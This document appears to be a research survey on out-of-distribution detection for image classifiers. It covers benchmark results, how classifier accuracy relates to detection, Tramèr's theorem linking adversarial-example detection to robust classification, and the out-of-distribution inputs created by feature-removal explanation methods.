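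So a classifier can become a much better detector without seeing any OOD examples, but retraining may not preserve the feature needed to detect a future OOD input. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) argues that ordinary training on data from a single domain confines the features to the few directions that separate the classes, and suppresses those that would reveal a change of domain. It proposes training the classifier to imitate some features of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, which supplies information from outside the ID data.

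Larger models and broader pretraining help for the same reason, but slowly. Li and colleagues found that even with the largest DINOv2 model they tested, the oracle had an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. In a comparison of 54 models, those with better ImageNet accuracy were generally better at detection. Among the most accurate models, however, the pretraining data mattered more than accuracy. Some detected ImageNet-OOD unusually well after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn, so their pretraining data already included the kinds of images that were supposed to be new.

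### Ensembles and an extra class

Some researchers hope to detect OOD inputs by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. The disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, uncertainty about the right model given limited data. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate, while OOD inputs remain just as possible. When they tested this with an approximate Bayesian method applied to a network's last layer, detection got worse with more training data and approached the performance of a single ordinary model.

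The argument is convincing for a last layer, because it has few weights and the data eventually determine them. It is weaker for ensembles of whole networks, because flexible networks can agree on every ID input and still disagree elsewhere. However, they are not guaranteed to disagree on the OOD inputs that matter.

Another idea is to add an "unseen" class to the classifier and train it on sample OOD images. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the unseen class because they resemble cups, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

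Li and colleagues still consider an extra class the most natural fix when builders can collect representative OOD examples. They also recommend pretraining on many classes and deciding first whether the system should flag a changed input or classify it anyway. That decision also affects whether to train on sample outliers, which can reduce accuracy on altered images of known classes.

For semantic shifts, they advise estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this depends on how likely the input would be under the OOD distribution and how common OOD inputs are. A classifier trained on ID data provides neither number, and in applications such as autonomous driving the builder may be unable to supply them either, because the unfamiliar objects differ each time.

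## How well do detectors perform beside the classifiers they protect?

Theory does not settle how much a post-hoc detector misses in practice. The best evidence comes from OpenOOD, a shared collection of datasets and code for running many detectors on the same trained networks. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports each network's classification accuracy next to its detection results. The table lists the AUROC of the softmax score and of the best of about 20 post-hoc detectors. ImageNet-1K is the standard 1,000-class ImageNet, and ImageNet-200 is a subset of it.

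| ID data | Classifier accuracy | Near-OOD, softmax | Near-OOD, best | Far-OOD, softmax | Far-OOD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 0.880 | 0.906 | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.3% | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.778 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet-200 | 86.4% | 0.833 | 0.837 | 0.901 | 0.939 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.2% | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.957 |

The best detector beats the softmax score by 0.03 to 0.11 on far-OOD data and by at most 0.03 on near-OOD data. Even these gains overstate what a builder could expect, because six different detectors share the eight "best" entries and a builder would have to know the test results to pick the right one.

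The gap in detector performance between near-OOD and far-OOD on ImageNet comes partly from how Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark. With 1,000 varied classes, they could not easily say which new classes were "near", so they sorted the OOD datasets by how badly detectors did on them. For CIFAR they sorted by content, and the gap is smaller. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds a category of "extreme" OOD images, which have nothing to do with the training data, and notes that some detectors struggle even with these.

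### Why accuracy and AUROC can't be subtracted

In the ImageNet-1K row, the classifier's accuracy of 76.2% and the softmax score's AUROC of 0.760 on near-OOD data are not directly comparable. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.1% and an AUROC of 0.5. Accuracy also counts single images, while AUROC counts pairs.

One way to compare a detector with a classifier is to convert the detector's AUROC into accuracy, the share of accept-or-reject decisions it gets right. If the ID and OOD scores follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres are one standard deviation apart, the AUROC is 0.76. When half of the inputs are OOD, the best threshold lies midway between the centres and gives 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for a coin flip. With the same curve shapes and share of OOD inputs, the best far-OOD AUROC of 0.957 corresponds to 89% accuracy.

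Another way to compare them is to convert the classifier's accuracy into the share of pairs in which it ranks the true label above a randomly chosen wrong one. When it classifies an image correctly, the true label ranks above all 999 others. If the true label came tenth whenever the classifier was wrong, it would still rank above 990 of the 999. The classifier would then rank 99.8% of these pairs correctly, far more than the detector does with its own pairs.

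This second comparison is unfair to the detector, because a random wrong label is usually easy to tell from the right one. A fairer test would make the alternatives equally similar in both tasks. For example, a builder could train a network on half of the dog breeds in a collection, then compare how well it distinguishes two similar breeds from the training set with how well it distinguishes a breed in the training set from a similar one outside it. The classifier would still have an advantage, because it has labelled examples of both breeds and the detector has examples of only one. Balachandran's experiments suggest that this missing information accounts for part of the detector's shortfall.

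Error rates at a working threshold are more useful to someone deploying the system. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports them for Swin-T, a small vision transformer, on two near-OOD datasets. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes outside ImageNet-1K, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-selected images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the softmax score also accepted 81% of SSB-hard and 61% of NINCO. The paper's new detector accepted 70% and 42%. It therefore caught only 30% of SSB-hard images, whereas Swin-T classifies 81.6% of ImageNet images correctly in OpenOOD.

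### Are better classifiers better detectors?

*Open-Set Recognition: a Good Closed-Set Classifier is All You Need?* (Vaze et al., 2022) reports that networks with higher accuracy on known classes were significantly better at open-set recognition, which means classifying known classes while rejecting unseen ones. The paper provided much of the support for the idea that detection improves along with accuracy. If that were true, builders could improve detection by training the best classifier they can.

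The correlation is weaker when the classifiers share an architecture. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) point out that earlier studies compared networks of different designs and sizes, often with only one or a few detectors. They tested 21 detectors on each of 56 ImageNet classifiers, using eight OOD datasets. The classifiers were all ResNet-50 networks and differed only in how they were trained.

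Among models no more accurate than the original ResNet-50 (76.2%), those with higher accuracy tended to be better at detection, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Among models above that accuracy, the correlation was −0.08. The first group consists mainly of models trained to resist deliberately altered images, which lowers their accuracy, so its correlation may be little evidence about ordinary training. The second correlation is too weak to show that accuracy harms detection in general, but results differ a great deal between individual training recipes. A model trained with AugMix, which varies the training images, had an accuracy of 77.6% and an average AUROC of 0.897. A recent recipe from torchvision, a popular software library, raised accuracy to 80.9%, but the average AUROC was only 0.743.

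In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) traced the same drop in torchvision's newer models to particular ways of altering the training images. Fixing these improved detection while accuracy stayed high, so the two goals need not conflict. Zhang and colleagues also found that AugMix improved both detection and accuracy. It raised the near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 0.782 to 0.822 for ASH, a detector that removes and rescales some of the network's features.

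Which detector works best also depends on the classifier. In Krumpl and colleagues' experiments, the kind of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variance in AUROC, the pairing of model with detector for 21%, and the choice of detector alone for only 7%. ASH, for example, had the highest AUROC of all the post-hoc detectors on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, but with Swin-T its AUROC on SSB-hard was 0.459, which is worse than guessing. Tajwar and colleagues (2021) had already found that no detector was consistently best across 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets.

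Pretraining on very large datasets helps. Zhang and colleagues compared three classifiers of the same size. The one that used features from DINOv2, which learned from unlabeled images, beat the one with ordinary ImageNet training at classification and at every kind of detection they tested. The third was CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies an image by comparing it with the class names. It did much better than ordinary ImageNet training on far-OOD data, but its near-OOD results were mixed.

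Detectors designed for CLIP have improved since then. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes one that also compares each image with texts that do not describe the ID classes.

| ID data | OOD data | AUROC | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | NINCO (near) | 0.842 | 61% |
| ImageNet-1K | Textures (far) | 0.967 | 18% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 0.918 | 37% |
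| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits (far) | 1.000 | 0% |

The last column again uses the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. Far-OOD detection can now be essentially perfect on some pairs, but near-OOD detection is still unreliable. Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, cite Fort and colleagues (2021) for the same gap in earlier detectors of this kind. Their own analysis suggests one reason, which is that a threshold loose enough to accept the ID images will also accept OOD images that match the names of the known classes nearly as well.

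Some systems keep updating the classifier during use so that it adapts to changing conditions. The detector must then also keep OOD inputs out of the data the classifier learns from. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, found that current methods filter these inputs imperfectly and have difficulty performing well on ID and OOD data at once.

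### Test sets full of normal images

Many of the older results are unreliable because some of the "OOD" images were ID. Bitterwolf and colleagues (2023) found that in some test sets for ImageNet, more than half of the images showed ID classes. If half of the "OOD" images are ordinary ID images, even a perfect detector will score one of those as more OOD than an image from the ID test set only half the time, so its AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A detector could score higher only by using an irrelevant cue, such as which website the photographs came from.

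*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) gives examples of OOD test images that belong to ID classes or look as if they do. One popular test set includes pastry dough as a new class, although ImageNet-1K already has a class for dough. Another includes basins as an OOD class, but many of the photographs look just like the ID class "lakeside". Replacing such images with photographs from another source causes a different problem, because the detector may respond to the new source rather than the new classes.

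Yang and colleagues built their own dataset, ImageNet-OOD, to try to avoid both faults. Its images come from ImageNet-21K, which also supplied ImageNet-1K, so both sets of photographs were gathered the same way. They removed every class that contains an ID class or belongs to one, along with all living things, whose categories overlap in confusing ways. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell from the ID classes by eye, which excluded violas because they look like violins. They spent another six hours removing mislabelled images, which left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

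Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 network architectures. With the change of source largely removed, newer detectors were hardly better than the softmax score at finding new classes, and they were more sensitive to changes that leave the label valid. When the researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier's confidence fell only from 1.00 to 0.98, but two newer detectors ranked the zoomed-in photograph almost 40% lower relative to the ImageNet-OOD images.

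OpenOOD v1.5 measured the effect of this sensitivity by adding corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes, which a detector should accept, to the ID test data. The softmax score's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K fell from 0.760 to 0.608, and most other detectors also lost more than 0.10. These images also lowered the classifier's accuracy, from 76.2% to 54.4%.

Benchmarks have improved. NINCO, the hand-checked dataset by Bitterwolf and colleagues, is now a standard part of OpenOOD, though Yang and colleagues warn that its images may still come from different sources than ImageNet's. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes. They also set aside OOD images for tuning, because some earlier papers had tuned their detectors on the test data. Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of datasets for classes that appear both in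 training and as OOD. The check flagged one pair, but only because it was hard, so this mistake does not seem widespread in standard benchmarks.

### What the newer detectors gained

Yang and colleagues conclude that newer detectors did well on earlier benchmarks, despite being barely better at finding new classes, because of how they treat ID images that the classifier gets wrong. The softmax score is low for many of these images, so a detector that uses it often flags them as OOD. Newer detectors accept more of them, which counts as a success because the images belong to known classes.

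Krumpl and colleagues measured this directly by splitting the ID images into those the classifier labelled correctly and those it mislabelled. The figures are averages over their models and kinds of OOD data.

| Detector | AUROC, correctly classified ID images against OOD | AUROC, misclassified ID images against OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.891 | 0.840 |
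| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 |

GRAM uses statistics from many layers of the network. The overall AUROC is an average of the two columns, weighted by the classifier's accuracy. The classifier gets 76% of the ID images right, so the overall AUROC for softmax is 0.76 × 0.907 + 0.24 × 0.677 = 0.85. For nearest neighbours it is 0.88, which is higher even though the method does slightly worse on the images that the classifier gets right.

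This is an improvement for someone who wants to collect pictures of new species, but a detector that accepts misclassified images is worse for someone who wants to catch the classifier's mistakes. Yang and colleagues note that studies of catching mistakes have repeatedly found that no detector beats softmax.

The split between correctly and incorrectly classified images also complicates the link between accuracy and detection. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues (2024) studied classifiers trained on partly wrong labels. They found a strong correlation between accuracy and detection performance, but it came almost entirely from the correctly classified images. Krumpl and colleagues found only weak correlations in either group, perhaps because they used a larger dataset and kept the architecture fixed.

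### Medical images

Detector rankings on everyday photographs do not carry over to medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 post-hoc detectors on three medical tasks. In MIDOG, the classifier looks for dividing cells in images of tumour tissue. In PhaKIR, it identifies instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. In OASIS-3, it distinguishes brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of each class that the classifier finds, and the AUROC of two detectors. ViM adds to the energy score a measure of how far an input's features deviate in directions where normal features hardly vary.

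| Task | Classifier F1 | Near-OOD, softmax | Near-OOD, ViM | Far-OOD, softmax | Far-OOD, ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG | 0.82 | 0.559 | 0.627 | 0.809 | 0.848 |
| PhaKIR | 0.80 | 0.502 | 0.811 | 0.325 | 0.553 |
| OASIS-3 | 0.74 | 0.535 | 0.984 | 0.785 | 1.000 |

The softmax score performs about as well as guessing on all the near-OOD data, although the classifiers work reasonably well. On the surgical videos it does worse on far-OOD data than on near-OOD data, which reverses the usual order. The classifier tends to be more confident about unfamiliar images than about normal ones. When it labelled an instrument a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% for normal frames but 94% for frames from robotic surgery on pigs.

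Lee and colleagues' detector, which combines Mahalanobis scores from several layers, did far better than ViM on the medical images, with near-OOD AUROCs between 0.918 and 0.995. But on ImageNet-1K it had the lowest near-OOD AUROC of any post-hoc detector in OpenOOD, 0.497. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its medical results may be misleading. The early layers it uses respond to basic features such as colours and edges, which change with the scanner or the staining method. It separated tissue almost perfectly when the cell type, species, scanner and laboratory all differed from the training data, but did much worse when only the cell type differed. A hospital using this detector might therefore get reliable warnings about a new scanner but miss an unfamiliar disease. The detector also had an advantage over the softmax score, because it learned how to weight its layers from sample OOD images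 drawn from the same datasets as the near-OOD test images.

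## Is detection easier than classification when inputs are deliberately altered?

Most benchmarks take their OOD images from sources unrelated to the detector under test. An attacker can instead create an adversarial example, a normal image changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Tests on CIFAR-10 usually let the attacker change each of an image's 3,072 colour values by up to 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, written as a distance of 8/255. People can hardly see such changes, but one ordinary network on RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers under attack, labels 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0% of altered ones.

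An adversarial example is literally OOD, because an attacker produced it. Unlike a photograph of an unfamiliar object, it still has a correct label, so a system can handle it by either rejecting it or labelling it correctly. The attacker also looks for the system's weakest point, so the relevant measure is performance on the worst altered version of each image, which an average such as AUROC doesn't capture.

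Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting tampering with an image has only a limited advantage over working out what the image originally showed. If computing time doesn't matter, a system that can reject images can withstand changes up to twice as large as one that must classify every image.

### Risk with and without rejection

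Tramèr defines a detector as a classifier that can also reject an input. Let x be an unaltered input chosen at random, with correct label y, and let ε be the largest change the attacker may make to x. Three kinds of risk matter here.

- Risk is the chance that the system fails to give x the label y.
- Robust risk is the chance that a classifier mislabels at least one input within ε of x (including x itself).
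- Robust risk with rejection is the chance that a detector either fails to label x correctly or gives a wrong label to at least one input within ε of x.

Under the last definition, a detector may reject any altered input without penalty, but rejecting the unaltered input x is an error. Otherwise a detector could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

For example, suppose that every normal input of class A is the number 0 and every normal input of class B is the number 10. A classifier that splits the line at 5 withstands any change smaller than 5. No classifier can withstand changes of 5, because an attacker could turn either number into 5. A detector that accepts only 0 and 10 withstands any change smaller than 10, which is twice the classifier's limit.

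### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose a detector has risk α, and robust risk with rejection β at distance ε. Tramèr shows how to build a classifier from it that has risk at most α, and robust risk at most β at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered input x̂, the classifier does the following:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, output its label.
2. If not, search for an input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and output the detector's label for x′.
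3. If there is no such input, guess.

To see why this works, take a normal input x on which the detector makes no errors within ε, and let x̂ be within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search is certain to find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search might find a different input x′, but by the triangle inequality

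d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so the detector's label for x′ is correct too. The classifier can therefore fail only on inputs where the detector fails, which keeps its robust risk at or below β. Its ordinary risk is at most α because it copies every label the detector gives.

The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver gets a string such as 110 and detects the error because the string is not a codeword. To correct the error, the receiver picks the nearest codeword, but this works only if noise flipped a single bit. In Tramèr's construction, normal inputs correspond to codewords and the attacker's changes correspond to noise.

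### From a classifier to a detector

The converse builds a detector from a classifier that has robust risk β at distance ε/2. The detector accepts an input only if the classifier gives the same label to every point within ε/2 of it. The detector's robust risk with rejection is at most β at distance ε.

Suppose the classifier correctly labels every point within ε/2 of x, and let x̂ be within ε of x. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels it correctly. If the detector accepts x̂, then the classifier gives x̂ the same label as the halfway point, so it labels x̂ correctly too.

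Tramèr states this result for any metric, but the proof needs the halfway point to exist. It exists for the usual distances between images, at least if pixel values can vary continuously. The result fails if, for example, the distance between any two different inputs is defined as 1.

Unlike the first direction, this one lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. The detector rejects any that lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, so its accuracy drops to the classifier's robust accuracy (one minus its robust risk). RobustBench's best CIFAR-10 classifier labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. Taken at face value, those figures give a detector that withstands changes of 16/255 on 73.71% of images but rejects or mislabels 26% of unaltered ones.

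### Two claims about CIFAR-10

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two hypothetical defences. Defence A is a classifier claimed to have 90% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255. Defence B, which can reject inputs, is claimed to have the same robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255.

Most researchers in 2022 would have doubted the first claim, because the best classifier trained without external data had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255. The second claim was harder to judge, because detectors had no comparable record and researchers expected detection to be easier. But the theorem shows that anyone who has defence B can build defence A from it without collecting more images. The second claim therefore deserves as much doubt as the first, unless unlimited computing time makes robust classification easier.

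That condition matters because the constructed classifier is far too slow to use. Changing each of 3,072 colour values by up to 4 steps in either direction allows 9<sup>3,072</sup>, or about 10<sup>2,931</sup>, different images. Finding one that a neural network accepts is in general an intractable optimisation problem.

Tramèr is suspicious because data, rather than computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. Adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images, can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set, so its errors on new images don't seem to come from a lack of computing power. This evidence covers only current methods, and Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether slower classifiers could be more robust.

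### What the reduction leaves out

The reduction preserves sample complexity, the number of training examples needed, because it uses the finished detector unchanged. Any proof that robust classification needs a lot of data at a given distance therefore implies that detection does too at twice that distance. (Tramèr's paper at one point gives half the distance, but the theorem implies double.) Proofs that robust classifiers take too long to find don't apply to detection, because the reduction turns even an efficient detector into an inefficient classifier.

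The theorem also doesn't cover distant OOD inputs. Robust risk with rejection depends only on what the detector does within ε of normal inputs, so a detector could have zero robust risk and still accept every picture of static. Pictures of static also have no correct label for a classifier to predict.

The theorem also doesn't apply to some nearby changes, because their size doesn't obey the triangle inequality. One example is a square sticker on an image, with size measured as the number of pixels it covers. Two 4-by-4 stickers in opposite corners of a CIFAR-10 image cover 32 pixels in total, but the smallest single square that covers both is the whole image, or 1,024 pixels.

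Another objection is that the definition of risk doesn't penalize a detector for rejecting an image because of a trivial change, which a builder may not want. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) instead penalizes the rejection of an altered input by an amount that depends on the size of the change. In the number-line example, if rejecting an input changed by up to 1 were penalized as much as a mistake, the detector would have to accept everything within 1 of 0 or 10. It could then withstand changes of up to 9 instead of 10, so rejection would help slightly less.

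### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. The check compared the estimated robust accuracy with rejection implied by each detector's results with the robust accuracy of the best known classifier at half the distance. Many papers did not report robust accuracy with rejection, so Tramèr added up the possible errors. For example, a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram et al. (2021) flagged up to 20% of normal images and missed up to 19% of altered ones, and its classifier was wrong on 5% of normal images. These errors total at most 44%, which leaves an accuracy of at least 56%.

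Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any that existed. The exceptions were the detectors by Roth et al. (2019) and Jha et al. (2019). The table compares these two with three of the twelve: the detector by Raghuram et al., one by Miller et al. (2019), and the Mahalanobis detector by Lee and colleagues that did well on house numbers. A distance given as a fraction is the most that any colour value may change. The other distances are Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

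| Detector | Data | Distance | Implied accuracy, at least | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghuram et al. | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Miller et al. | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Roth et al. | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Jha et al. | ImageNet | 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as "far beyond the state-of-the-art". This is fair for most of the twelve, but the margins ranged from 2 to 74 percentage points. The largest came from Raghuram et al.'s results on handwritten digits, where an attacker could change an image by more than the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit. The attacker could therefore often turn one digit into another, which no detector could defend against.

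An implausible implication doesn't prove that a result is wrong, but later tests completely broke many of these detectors. The original results were inflated mainly because most of the papers tested a fixed set of altered images that nobody had designed to get past the detector. In *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023), for example, one of the paper's models that could reject inputs had a robust accuracy of 59.2% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on classifiers, but only 45.8% under a test that took rejection into account.

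Certified defences avoid this problem because they come with a proof that no change within the given distance can succeed. Their results closely fit the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, the certified classifier of Zhang et al. (2020) had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and the certified detector of Sheikholeslami et al. (2021) had 37% at 8/255. When the distances were doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255.

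Tramèr takes this as support for the view that robust classification is about twice as hard as detection, measured by distance. But two pairs of numbers are weak evidence, and certified accuracy also depends on how good the proof methods are. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues later raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 5% by giving the network several reject classes instead of one (*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, 2022). Such a network is equivalent to one with a single reject class and an extra layer, but the extra layer makes the proofs looser. Some of the improvement may therefore come from tighter proofs rather than a more robust network.

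### Robust classification in 2026

Robust classifiers have improved since Tramèr's check but are still far from solving the problem. In April 2026, the best RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was the classifier with 73.71%, published in 2024. The best 2021 entry without extra data had 66.10%. MeanSparse reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but stronger tests lowered this to 73.10%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* reports 74.97% under AutoAttack for a model that isn't in the ranking. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports further gains from using a diffusion model's internal features during training.

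By comparison, the best ordinary classifier labels 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). Across the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Bunzel compared at 8/255, robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by an average of 7.6 percentage points, relative to ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

A claim of much more than 75% for a detector at 16/255 would therefore still imply a breakthrough in classification. At 8/255, the relevant comparison is with classifiers at 4/255, where accuracy can be much higher. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports robust accuracy of 42% at 8/255 and 62% at 4/255 for one fast training method that is well below the state of the art. Tramèr's limit of 79% for detectors at 8/255 is therefore probably out of date, and repeating the check would first require measuring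 a current classifier at 4/255.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the check to their own system, which had a robust accuracy of 73.9% at 8/255. This was below the 79% limit, so the result was at least not suspicious. Their system adapts Tramèr's construction to a learner that sees the unlabelled test inputs before it answers. In theory, adding rejection lets such a learner withstand changes three times as large, although the method may fail to find a suitable model. (Rejectron, an algorithm in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), also uses unlabelled test inputs, and comes with guarantees even for arbitrary changes.)

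Their experiments leave it less certain how much rejection helps without test inputs. At a perturbation size of 8/255, rejection raised an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 44.8% to 63.4%. But in their other test, a model that seems to be of the same kind scored 45.8%, which would make the gain only one point.

### Can computing power replace data?

The argument for distrusting strong detectors assumes that extra computing time does not make classifiers much more robust. Recent gains on RobustBench weaken this assumption a little. The best classifier trained on 300 million synthetic images, which the ranking doesn't count as extra data, so more computing during training did help. Tramèr's classifier, however, does its extra computing only after it receives an input.

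Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove that extra computation on each input can also help. Under cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task in which a system that uses it withstands attacks that defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. But the task is artificial, and it is generative, meaning that an input can have many correct answers. For image classifiers, they cite Croce et al. (2022), who tested defences that adapt to each input and found none more robust than a fixed model. Tramèr's suspicion therefore still seems reasonable for image detectors.

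Gluch and colleagues also consider attackers who can submit any input, however far from the normal ones. Tramèr's reduction doesn't apply there, because it requires a limit on distance and doesn't account for computing time. For classification, Gluch and colleagues prove that every task that can be learned efficiently enough has either a single attack that works against every defender with much less computing power than the attacker, or a single defence that works against every attacker with much less computing power than the defender. "Much less" means roughly the square root, such as a million operations against a trillion.

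The guarantees are numerically weak. In one version, the attack only has to make defenders wrong 10% of the time. The defence may be wrong on 25% of the attacker's inputs, or flag them at a rate only 0.005 percentage points different from the rate for normal inputs.

The proof relies on each input having one correct label. If two models disagree about an input, at least one must be wrong, so the defence can treat disagreement as a warning. In a generative task, two different answers can both be correct, so disagreement no longer implies an error. In an earlier version of the work, *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) found that detecting attacks and answering correctly despite them are equivalent for classification. But they proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that detection is harder for one generative task, where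 a system can answer correctly despite an attack that no system can detect.

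## Why do methods for explaining a model's decisions need a detector?

Most methods for explaining a single decision test whether a feature mattered by changing or removing it and observing the effect on the output. Many of the altered inputs are OOD, so the explanation can depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike any it was trained on or will receive in use. A detector can identify which altered inputs the method should ignore.

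### How explanations alter the input

Four kinds of explanation are common:

- Feature removal: the method removes parts of the input and measures how much the model's confidence falls. Most models need a complete input, so the method fills the gaps with something neutral, such as black pixels.
- Shapley values: the method removes features in every possible combination and divides the credit for the output among them.
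- Sufficient reasons: the method looks for a small set of features that fixes the decision whatever values the other features take.
- Counterfactuals: the method looks for a small change to the input that would change the decision.

All four can produce inputs that make no sense. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where combining two people's records can produce a husband who has never married. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows how such inputs can mislead. A classifier correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changed the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A method that relied on this output would rate the irrelevant parts as important.

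### Removing words from text

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) calls such explanations "socially misaligned", meaning that people expect them to reflect what the model learned from data, but they convey something else. For example, suppose someone trains a model to judge whether single words are positive or negative, then explains its decisions by replacing the word with a placeholder. The placeholder never appeared in training, so the model's output for it depends largely on design choices and random starting weights, and every explanation depends on that output.

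To measure the problem, Hase and colleagues trained two kinds of language model, BERT and RoBERTa, on two text classification tasks. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, using five removal methods, and measured how far accuracy fell. It fell least when they replaced the words with a placeholder or stopped the model from attending to them. Accuracy was up to 10 points lower when they replaced the words with zeros, and often more than 10 points lower when they filled the gaps with plausible words from a language model and averaged over the results.

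That last result is surprising, because plausible words should give the most normal-looking text. Accuracy may be a poor measure here. Plausible new words can turn a positive film review into a negative one, and a model that correctly classifies the changed review as negative will be marked wrong.

Hase and colleagues made the altered inputs in-distribution by adding a second copy of each example during training, with most of its words removed and the label unchanged. This raised accuracy on altered inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.7 points on average. A common measure of an explanation is how far the model's confidence falls when the chosen words are removed. With the retrained models, explanations found by random search scored up to 24 points lower on this measure. They conclude that OOD inputs make the measure too easy to satisfy, because it is easier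 to find words whose removal sends the confidence to an extreme.

Retraining avoids the need for a detector, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a model already in use. Sridhar and colleagues offer a correction that takes less computation and leaves the model unchanged. It adjusts the model's class scores with a linear formula, which has only six parameters for two classes. They fit the formula so that the prediction for a masked image matches the prediction for the full image, even when the mask covers the tumour, so the correction could also hide a real loss of evidence.

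### Two features that always agree

A small example shows what a detector contributes and what happens when it makes mistakes. The model takes two binary features, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, and outputs 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. In real data the features are always equal, so only (0,0) and (1,1) occur. We want to explain why the model outputs 1 for (1,1).

Let f be the model and x the input. A set of features S is a sufficient reason if

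f(x<sub>S</sub>; z<sub>rest</sub>) = f(x) for every z,

where the features in S keep their values from x and the rest take theirs from z. Fixing x<sub>1</sub> = 1 is not enough, because (1,0) gives 0. Fixing x<sub>2</sub> = 1 is not enough either, so the only sufficient reason is both features together.

Amir and colleagues call a detector used inside an explanation method a context indicator, written π, with π = 1 for the inputs that count. An aligned sufficient reason has to preserve the decision only on those inputs:

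if π(x<sub>S</sub>; z<sub>rest</sub>) = 1, then f(x<sub>S</sub>; z<sub>rest</sub>) = f(x), for every z.

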